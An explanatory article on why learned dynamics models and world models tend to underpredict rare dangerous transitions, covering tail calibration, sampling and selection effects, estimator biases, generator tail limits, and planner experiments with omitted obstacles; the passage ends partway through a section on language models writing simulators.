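# Why learned dynamics models underpredict rare dangerous transitions, and what corrects it

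## Learned dynamics models and three ways they can understate danger

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state of a system from its current state and, where there is one, the action taken. It learns its rules from recorded data, whereas a classical simulator uses equations written by an engineer. Robots use these models to choose movements, weather centres use them to make forecasts, and developers of automated vehicles run driving software in them before putting it on the road. A learned dynamics model used as a simulator for planning, training or testing is usually called a world model, and many recent ones produce their predictions as video.

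Much of the appeal of a learned dynamics model is that mistakes made inside it hurt nobody. But recordings of ordinary operation contain very few disasters, so a model trained on them may fit its data well and still give disasters too little probability. Anyone who relies on the model will then underestimate the danger.

### States, rollouts and planners

The model estimates a conditional probability distribution, p(next state | state, action). Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the true dynamics as a function, x<sub>k+1</sub> = f(x<sub>k</sub>, u<sub>k</sub>, w<sub>k</sub>), where x<sub>k</sub> is the state at step k, u<sub>k</sub> is the control input (the action) and w<sub>k</sub> is an uncontrolled disturbance. Because of w<sub>k</sub>, even someone who knew f perfectly could only give probabilities for the next state, and the model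 has to learn them. A transition is a single step from a state and an action to the next state.

In a made-up example, a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The state consists of the positions and speeds of both. The car can hold its speed or slow down, and one transition covers two seconds. In 100,000 such approaches, the pedestrian waits 98,900 times, steps half a metre onto the road and back 1,000 times, and walks two metres out, into the car's path, 100 times. In those last 100 cases, the car hits the pedestrian if it holds its speed, but can still stop if it slows down. A dangerous transition is one into a state that counts as a failure, here a collision. If the car holds its speed, the true probability of a dangerous transition is 1 in 1,000.

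The car's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. To produce a rollout, one starts in some state, lets the policy pick an action, draws the next state, and repeats. On a real road, every rollout takes time and may put a pedestrian at risk, but a computer can run thousands of them in a model. A planner uses these rollouts to choose what to do. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a common version in which the planner samples many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again from the state the system reaches.

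Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish planning with a model from training a policy on imagined rollouts and from evaluating an existing policy. A danger missing from the model does harm in all three cases, but at different times. A planner that finds no collision in its model does not slow down for the pedestrian ahead. A policy trained in the same model may still fail to brake long after its developers have stopped running the model, and an evaluator may approve a car that never learned to brake.

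### One predicted future or several

A deterministic model outputs a single prediction. Developers commonly train such models to minimise average squared error, and the single number that does this is the mean of the outcomes. In the pedestrian example, the mean distance from the kerb is (1,000 × 0.5 m + 100 × 2 m) / 100,000, or seven millimetres, although no pedestrian in the data moved that distance. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pedestrian who may wait, cross behind the car or step in front of it to show that squared-error training can favour an average of mutually exclusive futures. Training on absolute error would not help here, because it favours the median outcome, which is that the pedestrian waits. Running the deterministic model more often would not help either, because every rollout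 from the same state with the same actions is identical.

A probabilistic model outputs a distribution, or samples from one, so it can at least include the collision. But as Wu and colleagues note, a generator can render the rare crossing without assigning it a reliable probability. A collision video generated at an engineer's request may be useful training material, but a decision about braking depends on how likely the collision is.

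Those odds can be uncertain in two senses. Some of the uncertainty is randomness in the world, since the pedestrian may do one thing or another even given everything the car can detect. The rest comes from a lack of data. Wang and colleagues use the standard terms for these, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one model is based on a million approaches with 1,000 collisions, and another on a thousand approaches with one collision. Both may report 1 in 1,000, but that figure alone doesn't show that the first estimate is much more precise. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 in 1,000 for the larger data set, and from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180 for the smaller one. More data would narrow the second interval a great deal, but it would not make the pedestrian any more predictable.

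### Calibration in general and in the tail

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. When a model gives a 1% chance of collision, a collision should follow about 1% of the time. For quantities such as rainfall or distance, the usual check is to find the percentile of each outcome within its own forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated in this sense, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100.

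The trouble is that extreme events make up a tiny share of the outcomes, so they have almost no weight in a check of this sort. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore define a separate property for them. Choose a high threshold, count how many outcomes went past it, and divide by the number that the forecasts implied, which is the sum of the probabilities they gave to going past it. The result is the occurrence ratio:

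occurrence ratio = observed events / forecast events

A ratio above 1 means underprediction, and one below 1 means overprediction. Tail calibration requires the ratio to approach 1 as the threshold rises towards the most extreme possible outcome. It also requires accurate forecasts of severity, which is how far an outcome exceeds the threshold when it passes it. For a collision that either happens or does not, the occurrence ratio provides most of the information.

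A model can be very good on average and still fail this test. Here is such a model for the pedestrian:

| What the pedestrian does | Observed in 100,000 approaches | Forecast by the model | Observed / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 98,900 | 98,660 | 1.00 |
| Steps out half a metre and back | 1,000 | 1,320 | 0.76 |
| Walks two metres into the car's path | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |

The forecast mean is seven millimetres, exactly as in the data, and only 0.3% of the probability is in the wrong row. The model would score well on any overall measure of accuracy, but collisions happen five times as often as it forecasts. Changing the score may not expose the fault. Proper scoring rules are the standard way to rank probabilistic forecasts, but Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that none of them can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Allen and colleagues prove that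 combining several such rules does not solve the problem.

They also show that a forecaster can pass the percentile check and still misjudge the tail, and in one of their examples it overstates the danger. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster correctly spreads half of its probability between 0 and 1, then tosses a coin to place the other half. On heads, that half goes between −1 and 0, and on tails, between 1 and 2. The two biases cancel, so the percentiles are perfectly even. But outcomes above 0.99 occur 1% of the time, while the forecasts give them an average probability of 25.5%, so the occurrence ratio is about 0.04.

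Even an occurrence ratio of exactly 1 can hide large errors within groups. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 pedestrians are looking at a phone, and that they account for 90 of the 100 collisions. A model that doesn't account for phones and gives everyone a risk of 1 in 1,000 correctly forecasts 100 collisions in total. But it forecasts only 5 among the people with phones, where 90 occur, for an occurrence ratio of 18, and 95 among the others, where 10 occur. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend computing the ratio separately for groups that differ in what a forecaster could have known. This is particularly important for planning, which depends on the risk for the pedestrian ahead, so a correct total is of little use.

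### Model error, sampling error and selection effect

When somebody reports that a model "missed" a danger, at least three different things may have happened.

Model error means that the model assigns the danger the wrong probability. The model in the table puts the probability of a collision at 1 in 5,000, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. If a planner counts a collision as 2,000 times as bad as slowing down, the true expected penalty is 2 for holding speed and 1 for slowing down, so the car should slow down. But the planner calculates a penalty of only 0.4 for holding speed when it uses the model's probability, so the car holds its speed. Even a million rollouts would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely. In the extreme case, the model leaves the danger out. Aguilar Martín builds such models on purpose, for instance by deleting the wall from the code of a simulated cart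 and leaving everything else exact.

Even when the model is perfect, sampling error can hide a danger because the rollouts drawn from the model may not include it. If an event has probability r in each rollout, the chance that N independent rollouts all miss it is (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. Suppose a planner tests holding speed, and the probability of a collision is 1 in 1,000. A set of 100 rollouts will contain no collision about 90% of the time. With 1,000 rollouts, the chance of missing it is still 37%, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000. The risk estimate is correct on average over many planning rounds. With 100 rollouts per round, most rounds estimate zero risk, but the remaining 10% contain at least one collision and so overestimate the risk at least tenfold.

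Aguilar Martín applies the formula to rollouts in the true system, which a developer uses to check a model before accepting it. The same formula applies to the planner's rollouts, but missing collisions have different consequences there. If 500 recorded approaches include no collision, which has a probability of 61% in the example, the evidence is incomplete and the model may be wrong as a result, whereas if collisions are missing only from the planner's rollouts, more computation fixes the problem.

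Sampling error can come from how a planner chooses which actions to try, as well as from bad luck. In the cart experiment, one planner drew a new random push at every step. The pushes tended to cancel, so the cart never got far enough to reach the wall in any imagined rollout, and a correct model ranked the plans exactly as a model without the wall did. Aguilar Martín had to make the planner hold each push for several steps before the two models ranked the plans differently.

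A selection effect can make a forecast look too mild even when the model and the sampling are sound, because someone judges the forecast only on cases that turned out badly. Suppose a perfect model correctly gives each of 100,000 approaches a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, and an investigator pulls the files on the 100 that ended in collision. Over these files alone, the model forecast 0.1 collisions and 100 occurred, an occurrence ratio of 1,000. Over all 100,000 approaches, the ratio is 1. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this bias arises even if the forecasts are calibrated. The bias underlies the problem that *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) named after the forecasters it puts under pressure.

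The three can look much alike from the outside. A planner using the faulty model from the table gets 100 clean rollouts 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the perfect model, so one clean batch gives almost no evidence of which model produced it. Finding model error requires comparing the model's predicted probabilities with what happened in all cases, including uneventful ones. That comparison needs a fair number of real failures, which are scarce.

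The claim that learned dynamics models generally underpredict danger is still a hypothesis, which has to be tested for each kind of model and each kind of danger. When data are scarce, a model's estimate of a danger's probability can be too high as well as too low. Some learned traffic simulators produce far too many crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) corrects a driving model whose crash rates were unrealistically high. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) reports that crashes in another model were either absent or much too frequent, depending on the road junction.

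## What probability theory says about scarce dangers

A few results in probability and statistics guarantee that, under certain conditions, learned dynamics models underpredict danger. Most results on the question show only that underprediction is possible, and some show that overprediction is equally possible.

### The chance of missing a danger altogether

If a danger has the same probability r in each of N independent rollouts, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. When r is small, this is close to e<sup>−rN</sup>, which depends only on rN, the expected number of events. In the rarest setting that Aguilar Martín simulated, a randomly driven cart hit its wall with probability r = 0.0024. At that rate, the expected number of events in 1,000 rollouts is 2.4, and the chance of getting none is 0.9976<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 9%.

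If the data contain no examples of the danger, a better method of fitting the model cannot make up for their absence. Aguilar Martín proves that any method that checks models only at the recorded transitions gives identical scores to two models that differ only inside the dangerous region. Preferring the correct model therefore requires another source of information, such as a written specification or a prior assumption. A prior assumption can also give the danger too much probability, so missing examples do not always lead to underprediction.

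A model that copies the frequencies in a small data set errs in the same way as a planner with few rollouts. Its estimates are right on average across possible data sets, but most developers would get a model that is too optimistic, and a minority would get one that is much too pessimistic.

A separate acceptance test reduces the risk. If a model trained without an example of the danger always omits it, the test misses the omission only when the test data also lack an example. Aguilar Martín shows that the two exponents then add. With 1,000 training rollouts and 1,000 independent test rollouts, the chance that both sets lack an example is 0.9976<sup>2,000</sup>, or 0.8%. Testing on the training data again does not reduce the risk.

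These results assume that rollouts are independent, an assumption that is easily violated. Suppose that one day in ten is icy, and that the danger occurs in 2.4% of rollouts on icy days and never on other days. The average probability per rollout is still 0.0024. But a developer who records all 1,000 rollouts on a single day has a 90% chance of missing the danger, whereas the formula gives 9%. Aguilar Martín gives a version that doesn't require independence. It multiplies the terms (1 − r<sub>i</sub>), where r<sub>i</sub> is the probability of an event in rollout i given that none has occurred so far. In the example, r<sub>i</sub> starts at 0.0024 and falls to about 0.0002 after 100 clean rollouts, because by then the day is almost certainly not icy.

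### What a clean record can rule out

The same formula also works backwards. Suppose n independent trials have produced no event, and ask how large r could still be. A clean record has a probability of 5% when

(1 − r)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. If r were any larger, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on r. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

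A thousand clean rollouts are therefore consistent with an r of up to 0.003, which includes the cart's 0.0024. Ruling out 0.0024 would take about 1,250 clean rollouts. Aguilar Martín's bounds are a little wider, at 0.013 for 300 clean trials and 0.0019 for 2,000, because they come from two-sided intervals, which replace the 3 with about 3.8.

The rule of three does not by itself bias an estimate in either direction. An engineer will underestimate any danger that exists by treating a clean record as proof that r is zero, and will nearly always overestimate it by using 3/n as a best guess.

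The rule also assumes that somebody knows which danger to count. For dangers that nobody has listed there is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. Sort n observations into kinds, and let n<sub>1</sub> be the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next observation is of a new kind is

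n<sub>1</sub> / n

To see why, let kind j have probability p<sub>j</sub>. The chance that it appears exactly once in n observations is n p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected value of n<sub>1</sub>, the number of kinds seen exactly once, so the expected value of n<sub>1</sub>/n is the sum of p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. Each term in that sum is also the chance that kind j is absent from n − 1 observations and appears in the next. So n<sub>1</sub>/n is on average equal to the chance of seeing a new kind after n − 1 observations, and very slightly higher than the chance after n.

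Suppose a company sorts 10,000 test drives by what went wrong, if anything, and finds 30 kinds of incident that happened exactly once. The next drive then has about a 0.3% chance of producing a new kind of incident. A model that only reproduces recorded frequencies gives all new kinds a probability of zero, so it must underpredict them. Because its probabilities must add up to 1, it assigns the missing 0.3% to outcomes already recorded and therefore overestimates those on average. A model that generalises beyond its records can avoid both errors.

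The estimate assumes that drives are independent and that conditions don't change. It also depends on how finely the company sorts incidents into kinds. If every incident counts as its own kind, n<sub>1</sub>/n is the overall incident rate. The estimate can't be used to tell how many of the new incidents would be dangerous.

### Logistic regression on rare events

Even when the data contain some failures, the fitting method may introduce its own bias. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no event from measured features, and many neural network classifiers end in a layer of the same form. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the event, ln(π/(1 − π)) where π is its probability, are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the intercept.

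King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, were interested in wars. Their data had 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They argue that logistic regression underestimates the probability of such events, and for a simple case with one feature of known weight they derive an approximate bias in the intercept:

bias ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

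Here n is the number of observations and π̄ is the average probability of the event. For rare events, the numerator is close to −0.5 and the denominator is close to the expected number of events, so the bias is roughly −1/(2 × number of events). With five events, the log-odds are about 0.1 too low, which lowers the odds by about 10%. With 50 events, the error is 1%. Adding a million observations without the event hardly changes the bias.

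King and Zeng also give an intuitive explanation. Suppose events tend to occur at high values of some feature, such as crashes at high speeds. The slowest crash in a small sample is never slower than the slowest possible crash and is usually faster, so the model puts the boundary between safe and dangerous speeds too high.

However, an intercept that is too low on average doesn't necessarily mean that the estimated probabilities are also too low. Suppose the true rate is 2 in 1,000, and that half of all data sets of 1,000 observations contain one event and half contain three. A model with no features estimates the probability as 0.001 or 0.003, which average to the correct 0.002. Its intercept is the log-odds of that estimate, which averages −6.36 instead of the correct −6.21. Converting −6.36 back into a probability gives about 0.0017. The intercept is too low on average only because taking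 log-odds puts the low estimate further from the correct value than the high one.

Models with features behave similarly. Fitting by maximum likelihood, the usual method, makes the average predicted probability in the training data equal to the observed event rate, as King and Zeng note. In their simulations, the intercept was too low, but the feature's weight was too high, which made up for it. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) shows that Firth's correction, a popular way to reduce bias in the coefficients, can make the average prediction too high. In the paper's example, 5 of 100 people without a risk factor have an event, and so does 1 of 5 people with it. Maximum likelihood predicts 5% and 20%, for an average of 5.71%, which is the observed rate. Firth's correction in this example amounts to adding half a person to each of the four cells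 in the table of risk factor by event. It predicts 5.44% and 25%, for an average of 6.38%, or 11.6% too many events.

King and Zeng recommend a different correction that averages the prediction over the uncertainty in the coefficients. This raises low probabilities and biases the result upwards, which they accept because its typical error is smaller. With 20,000 observations and an event rate of 0.15%, predictions from their method and ordinary logistic regression still differed by up to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the feature's value.

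So if the form of the model is right and the data are finite, maximum likelihood estimates the intercept too low on average, but this does not force the predicted total below the observed total. Individual predictions may be too low or too high. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) adds that the risk of bias depends jointly on the amount of data and the rarity of the event, and that the gap between a model's estimate and the sample average widens as the model becomes more complex. King and Zeng likewise expected larger effects in neural networks, though they did not test any.

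### Squared error and the average outcome

With a deterministic model trained on squared error, the case for underprediction is much stronger. To see why such a model predicts the mean, let Y be the uncertain outcome and c the model's single prediction. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

The first part does not depend on c, and the second is zero when c equals E[Y], the mean of Y. A model with inputs can output a different c for each input, so its best prediction is the mean outcome given that input, known as the conditional mean.

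Suppose that, given everything the model can observe, the wind will be 20 with probability 0.99 and 60 with probability 0.01. The prediction that minimizes average squared error is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 60 = 20.4. If a crane becomes unsafe at 50, the model never predicts an unsafe wind, although one occurs 1% of the time. The training score barely reflects this problem, since the average squared error is 15.84 for the optimal prediction and 16 for a model that always predicts 20.

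This result holds even for a perfectly trained model with unlimited records, provided that the model minimises squared error and its inputs do not reveal which outcome is coming. If air pressure fell before every storm and at no other time, the same model, given the pressure readings, would correctly predict 60 on stormy days and 20 on the others, however rare the storms were.

Underprediction is also guaranteed only while the danger is fairly unlikely. In the example, the mean passes 50 once the probability of a storm exceeds 75%. At 80%, the model predicts 52 every time, so it always forecasts an unsafe wind, although the wind is unsafe only four times in five. But for the rare and poorly predictable dangers that concern a safety engineer, the model predicts too little danger.

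Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, use this argument to explain why deterministic weather models dampen local peaks. They point out that the argument does not apply to models that learn the whole distribution of outcomes.

### Generators that cannot produce heavy tails

Some models that do output a distribution are limited in a different way, by how they produce their samples. Many draw random noise from a Gaussian (a bell curve) and use a neural network to turn it into a prediction. Diffusion models do this gradually, removing noise over many small steps.

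The difficulty arises with heavy tails. A quantity X has a heavy tail if the average of e<sup>λX</sup> is infinite for every positive λ. Roughly, this means the chance that X exceeds a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t rises. If that chance is 1/t², for instance, doubling t only divides it by four. For a Gaussian, going from 5 to 10 standard deviations divides the chance by about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

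Now suppose the function T that turns noise into predictions has bounded slope. This means that there is a number L such that changing the noise by one unit never changes the output by more than L. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, and *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that networks built from linear layers and the usual activation functions have this property. To move the output more than t away from T(0), the noise Z must then be more than t/L away from zero. Therefore

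P(|T(Z) − T(0)| > t) ≤ P(|Z| > t/L) ≤ 2e<sup>−t²/(2L²)</sup>

The right-hand side falls faster than any exponential, so the output has a light tail. With L = 10, the probability that the generator's output is more than 100 away from T(0) is at most 1.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. If the true probability is 1/t², then at t = 100 it is 1 in 10,000.

Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* that a function of bounded slope cannot turn light-tailed noise into a heavy-tailed output, in any number of dimensions. They also trained a generator called Real-NVP on heavy-tailed data. On their scale, where a larger number means a heavier tail, the data scored 0.81, while the noise and the trained generator both scored 0.15. *Pareto GAN* (2021) shows that if the noise has a fixed range, the output does too, so anything outside that range gets a probability of zero.

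*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) extends the result to diffusion models and several other types of generative model. Neither more data nor a larger network removes the limit. Tam and Dunson trained generators on 10,000 samples from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The generated samples matched the centre of the data well but had no outliers. A generator trained on 16 years of daily returns from two American stock indices reproduced the correlation between them but made extreme days much too mild.

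The theorem guarantees underprediction only if the true tail is heavy, the noise is light-tailed and the slope is bounded. The guarantee also applies only far enough out in the tail, and how far depends on L. For diffusion models, Tam and Dunson's bound multiplies the slope limits of all the steps. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 1.1 each, the product is about 2 × 10<sup>41</sup>, which makes the bound too loose to rule out anything an engineer would care about. For these models, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Some dangers, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, either happen or don't, so they have no real tail and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

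Dangers of that kind run into a related problem. Without assuming a bounded slope, Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* that a generator needs very steep stretches to produce two well-separated groups of outcomes with little in between. Suppose again that the wind is 20 or 60, and that no more than 1 in 1,000 generated winds may fall between 25 and 55. An increasing function then has to climb 30 units within a band of noise that has a probability of 0.001. Near the 99th percentile of a Gaussian, this band is only about 0.04 wide, so the average slope there is about 800. Such steep stretches can amplify numerical errors. When Tam and colleagues trained a generator on data with two groups, it left one out completely. If the missing group is the dangerous one, the generator underpredicts danger, but the theorem doesn't determine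 which group goes missing.

Attempts to fix the tails either start from heavier-tailed noise or use a function whose slope has no limit, according to *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024). Pandey, Pathak and colleagues took the first approach in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024), replacing Gaussian noise with noise from a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. They tested it on weather forecasts one hour ahead. The ratio of a forecast's spread to its typical error should be about 1. For the amount of liquid water in a column of air, the ratio rose from 0.20 to at most 0.31, still far too low. For vertical wind, it rose from 0.87 to 1.05 and the match in the tail improved, but the average error grew by about a tenth in the same setting.

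Later tests were less encouraging. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) compared two heavy-tailed diffusion models, including that of Pandey and colleagues, with Gaussian ones. With 20,000 to 25,000 training samples in 150 dimensions, the heavy-tailed models did not consistently do better. On synthetic data, the Student-t model produced almost the same tails as a copy with its network switched off, which suggests that the tails came mostly from the noise rather than the data. Both heavy-tailed models did learn a realistic tail for wildfire sizes, a one-dimensional problem. Each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but the results are a reason to doubt that matching the noise to the tail is enough when examples are scarce. Heavy-tailed noise can also produce too many extremes.

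### How small a model's mistake can be

Bounded slope has an advantage too, because it prevents a large mistake from hiding in a tiny region. Suppose the true dynamics and the model both have slopes of at most L, and that they differ by η at one combination of state and action. Moving a distance s away changes each of them by at most Ls, so the difference between them shrinks by at most 2Ls. They must therefore still differ by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

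(η − ε) / 2L

Aguilar Martín turns this into a minimum volume for the region of disagreement. With k state and action variables in total, and distance measured as the largest change in any one of them, the volume is at least

((η − ε) / L)<sup>k</sup>

Near the edge of the possible states, part of the region may lie outside them, which can reduce the minimum volume by a factor of up to 2<sup>k</sup>. Aguilar Martín calls this the localization budget. An error can be confined to a smaller region only if the slope becomes steeper. For example, with η = 1, ε = 0.1 and three variables (position, speed and action), the error fills a volume of at least 0.027 when L = 3 and at least 0.000027 when L = 30.

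Program code has no such restriction. A line such as "if the cart reaches the wall, set its speed to zero" makes the speed jump, which no finite L allows. If a programmer leaves the line out, the program is wrong at the wall and exactly right everywhere else, so tests that never reach the wall cannot reveal the mistake. A smooth error has to spread out, so random tests may find it more easily. In one comparison by Aguilar Martín, a rollout exposed a smooth error 18% of the time and a missing wall 14%.

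The budget is less reassuring for large models. With 20 variables and L = 3, the minimum volume in the example falls to about 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. Volume is also a poor guide to how often a system visits a region, since most combinations of position, speed and action may never occur in practice. Real collisions change speeds so abruptly that the true dynamics have an enormous slope, which makes the budget tiny. The result also doesn't imply underprediction, because it concerns only the size of the region where the model is wrong, and the model may overpredict the danger there as easily as underpredict it.

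### Small errors over long rollouts

So far the errors have concerned a single prediction. A rollout chains many of them together, and a small error in each step can become a large one. Suppose the true probability of a collision is h in each step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of at least one collision in T steps is then

1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>

If the true h is 0.001 and the model's is 0.0002, the results are as follows:

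| Steps | True probability of a collision | Model's probability | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 18.1% | 45.1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 86.5% | 13.5 |

At first the difference grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, then it shrinks once a collision becomes nearly certain in the model as well. But the model's relative error in the probability of getting through safely keeps growing. The model overstates this probability by a factor of 2.2 at 1,000 steps and about 3,000 at 10,000 steps.

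A more general bound covers any kind of error in the transitions. Suppose that, from every state, the model's probability for any event in the next step is within ε of the true one. One can then run the model and the real system side by side so that they diverge with probability at most ε per step. Over T steps they diverge with probability at most Tε, so the model's probability for any event in the whole rollout is wrong by at most Tε. Cherkaoui and colleagues prove that errors can add up in this way without cancelling. They study the denoising steps inside a diffusion model, but the same mathematics applies.

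A longer rollout makes an existing error larger but doesn't determine whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate. A model that slightly overestimates the hazard at each step will greatly overestimate it over a long rollout. If the errors differ in sign from step to step, they may cancel.

A model with the correct average hazard can still be wrong within groups, as with the pedestrians looking at their phones, and over a long rollout it can also get the total wrong. In the icy-day example, a model that knows nothing about ice and always uses the average of 0.24% predicts a 91% chance of at least one event in a day of 1,000 rollouts. The true chance is 10%, because nine days out of ten are perfectly safe. The model therefore greatly overstates the danger of a typical day.

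## Experiments in which a planner meets a danger its model left out

The errors described so far can go in either direction, and whether they affect a decision is partly luck. Luck matters much less with a planner, because it compares many actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. An action can rank first because it is good or because the model understates its danger.

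### Why choosing the best prediction makes an error worse

In a hypothetical example, a car at a junction can turn carefully, with a collision risk of 4 in 1,000, or take one of several tighter lines, each with a risk of 8 in 1,000. For each option independently, the model's estimate is equally likely to be half the true risk, the true risk, or one and a half times the true risk, so each estimate is right on average. The planner takes the option with the lowest estimate and prefers the careful turn in a tie.

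| Tighter lines available | Chance that the planner picks one | Estimated risk of its choice, per 1,000 | True risk of its choice, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 11% | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 23% | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 32% | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Each extra option the planner considers lowers the predicted risk of the plan it chooses but raises the actual risk to the car. The model's overestimates of risk don't cancel its underestimates, because the planner passes over options that look too dangerous and chooses ones that look too safe.

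In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. They proposed adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, giving that expectation more weight when the estimate is less reliable. The curse changes the choice only if the errors differ between options. A model that halved every risk would underestimate the risk of the careful turn, but the planner would still choose that turn.

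Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, usually call this problem model exploitation. A planner may compare hundreds of action sequences at every step, and a policy trained inside a model gets far more attempts, so either is likely to find places where the model predicts better outcomes than would really occur. Earlier work mostly concerned models that were slightly wrong everywhere, whereas Aguilar Martín asked what a planner does with a model that is exact everywhere except at one obstacle.

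### A cart, a pendulum and two sticky patches

In the first test system, a cart moves along a line for 80 steps. A small reward sits on the left, and one about three times as large sits on the right, behind a wall that stops the cart. A planner whose model includes the wall drives the cart left. If the model leaves out the wall, it predicts that the cart will coast through to the large reward, so the planner drives right.

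Before using a model, a developer checks it against 40 rollouts of a randomly driven cart and accepts it if every prediction matches. The farther away the wall is, the less often random driving reaches it:

| Wall position | Random rollouts that touch the wall | Chance that a model without the wall passes | Average return, wall in model | Average return, wall missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | under 0.0001% | 17.77 | 0.00001 |
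| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

At every position, the planner with the faulty model drove into the wall in all 20 episodes and stayed there. It made a new plan at each step but never compared its last prediction with what had happened, so it kept pushing right. From the first row to the last, contact with the wall becomes about 130 times rarer under random driving, but the planner still hits the wall in every episode. How often a danger appears in the data can therefore be a very poor guide to how often a planner will meet it.

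The same thing happened with a pendulum with a hard stop at a set angle. Random pushes reached the stop in 0.07% to 29% of rollouts, depending on the angle, but the planner whose model lacked the stop hit it in every episode. In the patch field, a point moves across a plane towards a reward behind two sticky discs. A planner whose model lacked the discs got stuck at the edge of one in every episode and received no reward, while planning with the correct model gave a return of about 18 to 21.

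A stricter acceptance test would not have caught the omission. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from a billionth to 0.3, and the model without a wall passed equally often, because it is exactly right until the cart touches the wall and then wrong by about 4. The test results were also a poor guide to how much a model's errors would hurt the planner. A model with twice the true drag failed every time, although its errors did not reduce the planner's return. With the wall at position 8, the model without a wall passed 67% of 300 trial tests, but the planner lost nearly all of its return when using it.

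The planner reaches different places from those reached in random driving. Aguilar Martín calculated the region of positions, speeds and actions in which a model that passes the test is very unlikely to have an error as large as the one at the wall, assuming that the dynamics and the model are both reasonably smooth. Only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries to its model fell in that region. The wall violates the smoothness assumption, so the guarantee does not cover it even there.

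The effect of an omission also depends on the planner. A second planner, which repeatedly narrows its search around the best sequences found so far, performed almost as well with the same faulty models because its simulated paths rarely went as far as the obstacle. Aguilar Martín warns that this doesn't show the planner is safe, since a search that misses a reward that exists only in the model can also miss a real one. Optimistic omissions also don't always do harm. When a stretch of strong extra drag replaced the wall, a planner whose model included the drag often settled for the small reward, while one whose model left it out pushed through and did better.

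A simple repair is to mark any place where the real outcome contradicts the model's prediction and discard plans that pass through it. On the cart and the pendulum, one contact was enough to free the planner at every setting. On the patch field, 7 of 20 episodes at the farthest setting still ended with the planner stuck. The repair also requires the system to survive its first contact, so it cannot help when that collision is fatal.

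All three systems are artificial, and their designer deliberately put the reward behind the obstacle, so they can't show how common such omissions are in practice. Because their true dynamics are known exactly, though, they do demonstrate that a model can match every sampled transition and still make a planner fail every time.

### When a language model recovered the missing rule

In these experiments a person had deleted the obstacle. Aguilar Martín also had two language models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, write the simulators as code. The language models received 40 random rollouts and the equations of motion without the obstacle, and could revise their code when it did not match the rollouts.

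When the cart's wall was at position 8, half of the 40 independent samples contained no contact with it. As the theory predicts, all 20 programs built from those samples omitted the wall, passed the test and led the planner into the wall.

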